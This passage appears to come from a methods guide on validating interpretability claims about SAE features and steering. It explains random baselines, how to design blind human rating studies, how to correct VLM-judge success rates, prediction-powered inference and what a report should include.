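Causal tests change a feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing features could edit facts, for example by replacing some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and those that stayed near their random starting points did as well or slightly better. SAEs with fixed random directions scored only 0.57 to 0.62, so the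 test detected some benefit from learning. But random directions still reached most of the ordinary score, perhaps because a set of more than 70,000 directions will contain some useful combinations by chance. Causal tests therefore need random baselines as much as label scores do.

### Where human ratings are needed

None of these tests can replace people entirely. A random baseline can't show whether a labeller and a judge both overlooked the branches behind a bird. An independent person might notice the branches, especially one who described the images before seeing the label. The baseline might also hide such an error, because a judge that misreads outputs from both the real and the random version can still produce the expected difference between them.

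Some claims are also about people. If researchers claim that a label helps someone predict when a feature will activate, they have to ask people to make predictions. If they claim that steered text remains readable, the evidence is readers' opinions, which a judge's score estimates. Neither a causal test nor a comparison with a random network can settle these questions.

A claim about the network needs both human checks of the judge and comparisons with controls. Suppose researchers say that a feature represents polar bears and that strengthening it makes a VLM write about them. People can check whether the judge correctly distinguishes polar bears from other white animals in new images, including images that activate the feature only moderately. Running the same labelling procedure on a randomised copy of the network would show how much of the label score depends on training. For the steering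 claim, the researchers could also steer the model along random directions at a comparable strength, because random directions can produce effects that pass a judge's filter, as they did in *Many Are My Names*. Human raters could score outputs from the real and random directions without knowing which were which, so the measured difference would not depend on the judge.

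## Designing and reporting a human validation study

Suppose researchers want to compare two steering methods, A and B, on 1,000 features of a model that generates images. Each method steers the model toward each feature's label once, producing 2,000 images. A VLM judge is given each image with the label and marks it as a success or a failure. Human raters have time to rate only a few hundred, so the value of their ratings depends on decisions the researchers make before rating begins.

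### From the claim to the sample

Researchers should first write down a claim that the ratings could contradict, such as "A produces a recognisable, undamaged picture of the labelled concept for more of these features than B does". Because this claim compares methods, people need to rate both methods' images for the same features. Testing a claim about how well the judge scores single outputs requires a sample of outputs, and testing a claim about labels requires both images that match the label and images that don't.

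Researchers should also account for items that aren't independent. Images made by steering the same feature tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them provide less information than ten images from different features. If results for images from the same feature have a correlation of 0.3, an average over 400 images, ten from each of 40 features, is about as precise as an average over 108 images that each come from a different feature.

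The sample should include images from every method, layer and steering strength that the claim covers, drawn at random within each group. It should also include unsteered images, because some concepts appear without steering. If neither the human raters nor the judge find the concept in any of 50 unsteered images, its true rate without steering is probably below about 6%.

When either failures or successes are rare, researchers need to oversample them. Suppose the judge passes only 100 of 1,000 images. A random sample of 100 would contain about ten passes, so the researchers instead draw 50 passes and 50 failures.

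| Judge's verdict | All images | Rated by people | Successes according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| Fail | 900 | 50 | 5 |

People found 45 successes, and the judge passed 40 of them. Each rated pass represents two images and each rated failure represents 18, so about 170 of the 1,000 images are successes, and the judge passed 80 of those. Its sensitivity, the share of real successes it passes, is therefore about 47%, whereas the unweighted counts give 89%. Sampling by judge score is useful only if the researchers record each image's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

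### Rating without clues

Human raters and the judge should receive the same evidence and the same rubric, which should include a rule for borderline images. A pilot on images outside the main study will show where the rubric is unclear. Raters shouldn't know which method or steering strength produced an image, what the judge decided or how other raters answered. Researchers should randomise the order of the images and, in paired comparisons, which image appears on each side and which pole raters are asked about.

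Each rater should see images from both methods. If different raters scored each method, a difference in strictness between the raters would look like a difference between the methods. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) recommends attention checks and an "exam set" of items with known answers, which help identify careless or poorly trained raters. The researchers should set the rule for excluding raters in advance, since they could otherwise exclude people for disagreeing with the judge.

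### Fixing the judge before the test

Researchers usually adjust a judge's prompt after looking at its mistakes. If they do this with the same images they later use to test the judge, its measured agreement with people will be too high. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that even informal changes made after reading a few disagreements cause this problem.

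*REALITYBENCH* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) adjusted and tested a scorer on separate sets of rendered photographs of solar installations and vehicle repairs. The scorer was a program with access to the details of each scene, but the same design works for a VLM judge. Six raters judged whether photographs met a written requirement, without seeing the scorer's verdict. The researchers adjusted the scorer on 60% of the photographs, froze it, and then looked at the other 40% once. On 95 of these held-out photographs, the scorer agreed with the human majority 82% of the time (95% interval 75–90%).

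*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes how a researcher's choices of model, prompt, settings and output categories can lead to false conclusions, including by accident. Preregistration limits this freedom by putting the plan in a dated public record before the results exist. For a judge, the plan should cover:

- the exact model version, prompt and settings
- how to turn its answers into scores and what to do with invalid ones
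- the sample size and the rules for excluding items
- the coefficients and the thresholds that would count as success.

The thresholds should follow from the claim. If the researchers expect A to beat B by 20 percentage points, they might require the judge's gap to be within five points of the human raters' gap.

Preregistration is weaker for language models than for experiments on people, because anyone can run an existing model privately before registering the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore suggest running the registered analysis on the first eligible model released after registration. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two text tasks with no real effect. When a configuration produced a false effect in one model, it failed to do so in the next model about 73% of the time.

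That leaves more than a quarter of the false effects, so researchers still need human ratings. But the approach suits a validation study well because the images stay the same, so researchers can run a new judge on them and compare its scores with the human ratings they already have.

### How many items to rate

The LENS study's correlation of about 0.75 over 75 outputs had a 95% interval of roughly ±0.1. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many independent items, so a study would need about 300 to narrow it to 0.70 to 0.80.

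These numbers apply to each group the researchers make a claim about. If they divide 300 images equally among two methods and two layers, each combination has 75 images. With 12 combinations, each has 25, and a correlation of 0.75 has an interval of about 0.50 to 0.88.

Comparing success rates may take more items than estimating a correlation. Suppose people rate both methods' images for 200 randomly chosen features, and exactly one method succeeds on 40% of them. The confidence interval for the difference in success rates is then about ±9 percentage points, so 200 features are enough to confirm a 20-point gap but far too few to confirm a 5-point gap. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 615 features.

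Researchers must also decide how many people should rate each image. Suppose they can collect 600 ratings, and two people's ratings of the same images correlate at 0.5. Three ratings on each of 200 images would give a confidence interval for the average score about 40% wider than one rating on each of 600 images. Using more images reduces the uncertainty from the choice of images as well as the noise in the ratings, whereas adding raters reduces only the noise.

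*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real text data. With a fixed number of ratings, rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. However, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that using fewer items with more responses each can sometimes make results more reproducible, even with fewer responses overall. The best balance probably depends on how much raters disagree about each item and which measure the researchers use.

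The number of different raters also matters, because a strict rater affects the score of every image they rate, and adding images won't average this out. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Giving separate batches to separate groups of raters also increased the variance.

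A reasonable compromise for the 1,000 features is to collect one rating for each method's image on 200 features, spread over many raters, and two more ratings per image on 50 of those features. This takes 600 ratings, and the repeated ones show how well people agree. If the researchers want to claim that the judge can replace a human rater, they can use the alternative annotator test, for which Calderon and colleagues suggest 50 to 100 items.

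### Correcting a judged success rate

Once people have rated a sample, the researchers can estimate how the judge's errors distort its success rates. They need its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of real failures that it marks as failures. The rate that the judge reports is

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If a method succeeds on 30% of features, the judge passes 27% of features correctly and another 21% by mistake, so the observed success rate is 48%. A second method with a true rate of 60% has an observed rate of 66%. The judge therefore shrinks the 30-point gap between them to 18 points. With these error rates, it overstates any success rate below 75% and understates any above it.

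Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first method this is (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.30, and for the second it is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.60. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the estimates.

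*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2025) provides an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. This uncertainty can be large. If people rate 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the interval for a true rate of 0.30 is about ±0.11, even with unlimited judge scores. If people instead rated 200 random images from the method, and the judge was not used, the interval would be about ±0.06.

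Lee and colleagues found a similar result in real data. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two text answers is better. None of the judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human ratings alone, though one judge was on an easier text benchmark.

The formula still works when the success rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose people rated images from one layer, where the true rate was 0.50 and the judge reported 0.60. At another layer, the true rate is 0.20 and the judge reports 0.42. Subtracting the original error of 0.10 would give 0.32, but the formula gives the correct 0.20.

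### When the judge treats two methods differently

The judge's sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the two methods. Suppose A succeeds on 50% of features and B on 45%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on A's images. On B's images, its sensitivity is 0.95 but its specificity is only 0.7, perhaps because B's failures contain fragments of the concept.

| | Method A | Method B |
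|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Rate according to the judge | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Corrected with each method's own error rates | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Corrected with pooled error rates | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The judge ranks the methods in the wrong order. Correcting each method separately fixes this, but pooling the human ratings to estimate a single sensitivity and specificity increases B's false lead from 9 to 13 points.

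*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows the same reversal in real data. Two judges marked text answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges' raw scores put it about 12 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 22 points behind with one judge and 33 with the other, and the 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges' J was at most 0.18 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

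Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. But a small difference is not enough to justify pooling. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, yet the pooled correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind the other model, though the two were almost equally accurate.

### Prediction-powered inference

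Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a few human ratings with many judge scores. It estimates the judge's average error from the human ratings and uses the judge scores to reduce the uncertainty left by the small human sample. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies PPI to the difference between two systems, which is also what a study comparing two steering methods needs to estimate.

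For each feature, let h be the human score for A minus the human score for B, and let j be the same difference according to the judge. The estimated gap is

gap = λ × (average j on unrated features) + average of (h − λj) on rated features,

where λ controls how much the estimate relies on the judge. Suppose the judge puts B ahead by 9 points on the 800 unrated features. On the 200 rated features, it puts B ahead by 7 points, but people put A ahead by 6. The judge's error on the rated features is therefore 13 points in B's favour. With λ = 1, the estimate is −9 + 13, so A leads by 4 points. With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge and A leads by 6.

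Because the rated features are a random sample, the judge's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the rest. The final estimate is therefore right on average for any fixed λ, however biased the judge is. Researchers usually choose the λ that minimizes its variance. If the judge's differences are unrelated to the human ones, this λ is 0, and the final estimate uses only the human ratings.

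The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between h and j across features. Arawjo gives the number of human-rated features that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)],

where n is the number of rated features and N is the total. With 200 of 1,000 features rated, a ρ² of 0.5 makes the ratings worth 333. The interval for the gap, which was ±9 points with human ratings alone, narrows to about ±7. With a ρ² of 0.25, the ratings are worth only 250. In neither case could the researchers confirm a gap of five points.

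The correlation between h and j may be much lower than the correlation over all outputs, which also increases when a judge recognises that some concepts are easier to draw. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 human-rated items per condition.

One of his examples shows that judges' scores can need correction even when they agree well with human scores. He used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all the essays, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six text-only judges scored the same essays, and their average scores agreed with human scores at a weighted κ of 0.66 on a sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges' scores did differ significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges scored one topic too high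 and another slightly too low. With PPI, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings of this kind were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias can be statistically significant and look like a real effect.

PPI can't correct mistakes in the human ratings. If raters wrongly classify 10% of images and the true success rate is 30%, they will report a rate of 34% on average, and PPI will estimate that rate instead of the true one. PPI also depends on random sampling, so researchers who deliberately sample some kinds of images more heavily than others must use weights. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier ratings did not influence which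 items people rated next. Unlike the formula based on sensitivity and specificity, PPI can be biased when the ratings come from a layer with a different success rate, as in the example above.

PPI is the better choice for the 1,000 features because the researchers can draw a random sample from the images they want to compare. Fiedler also found it the most dependable correction in his comparisons. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

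### What to report

An agreement coefficient is more useful when it appears next to the results that the judge's labels and the human labels would each give. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports both in a study of whether image generators put the object mentioned first on the left. Expert annotators and four VLMs labelled the same 2,400 images from nine generators. Two of the VLMs, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, agreed with the annotators with κ values of 0.81 and 0.72.

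One measure used prompts that named two objects in the opposite order to their normal positions, such as "3" before "9" on a clock face. People judged 9.2% of the usable images correct, Qwen 12.5% and InternVL 24.3%. Replacing people with InternVL would have more than doubled the success rate, which readers couldn't have guessed from its κ. The comparison combines all nine generators, so it can't show whether a judge favours some of them.

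The direction of errors is just as important. Perrault and colleagues report that their scorer accepted 4 of the 62 photographs that people rejected, and rejected 13 of the 33 that people accepted. Its specificity was therefore 94% and its sensitivity 61%, a difference that the overall agreement of 82% doesn't show. They also state that four of the six raters were authors, which readers need to know because authors may interpret a requirement differently from other people.

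For a study of steering or labels, a report should state:

- who rated the items, how the researchers recruited and trained them, and whom they excluded
- exactly what the raters and the judge saw, including whether the judge received images, text or both
- how the researchers chose the items, with the number from each method, layer and strength and any weights
- the judge's version, prompt and settings, and which data the researchers used to adjust it
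- how well people agreed with one another and how the researchers combined their ratings
- the judge's errors in both directions, separately for each method and for images and text
- whether each success rate is a raw judge score, a human rating or a corrected estimate
- what the intervals cover, such as the choice of features, the human sample or repeated runs of the judge.

Researchers should release the individual human ratings along with the outputs and judge scores. Others could then calculate correlations within each method, apply a different correction or test a newer judge without recruiting raters again.

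The table lists the minimum evidence for some common claims. The sample sizes in this section apply to each row separately.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The judge can replace a human rater on these outputs | Several independent raters on a random sample, with a test and threshold fixed in advance |
| The judge can tell better outputs from worse ones | The correlation with human scores within each method |
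| The judge works for images and text | Separate human checks of each |
| Method A succeeds on 60% of features | Human ratings of a random sample, or a corrected judge score, with an interval |
| Method A is better than method B | Blind ratings of both methods on the same random features, and an interval for the gap that excludes zero |
| This steering strength works best | Ratings at strengths that are too low and too high, on features not used to choose the strength |
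| The label describes the feature | Human answers for images that match the label and images that don't, across the range of activations |
| The effect comes from this feature | Blind ratings of outputs from the feature, from random directions of similar strength and from the unsteered model |
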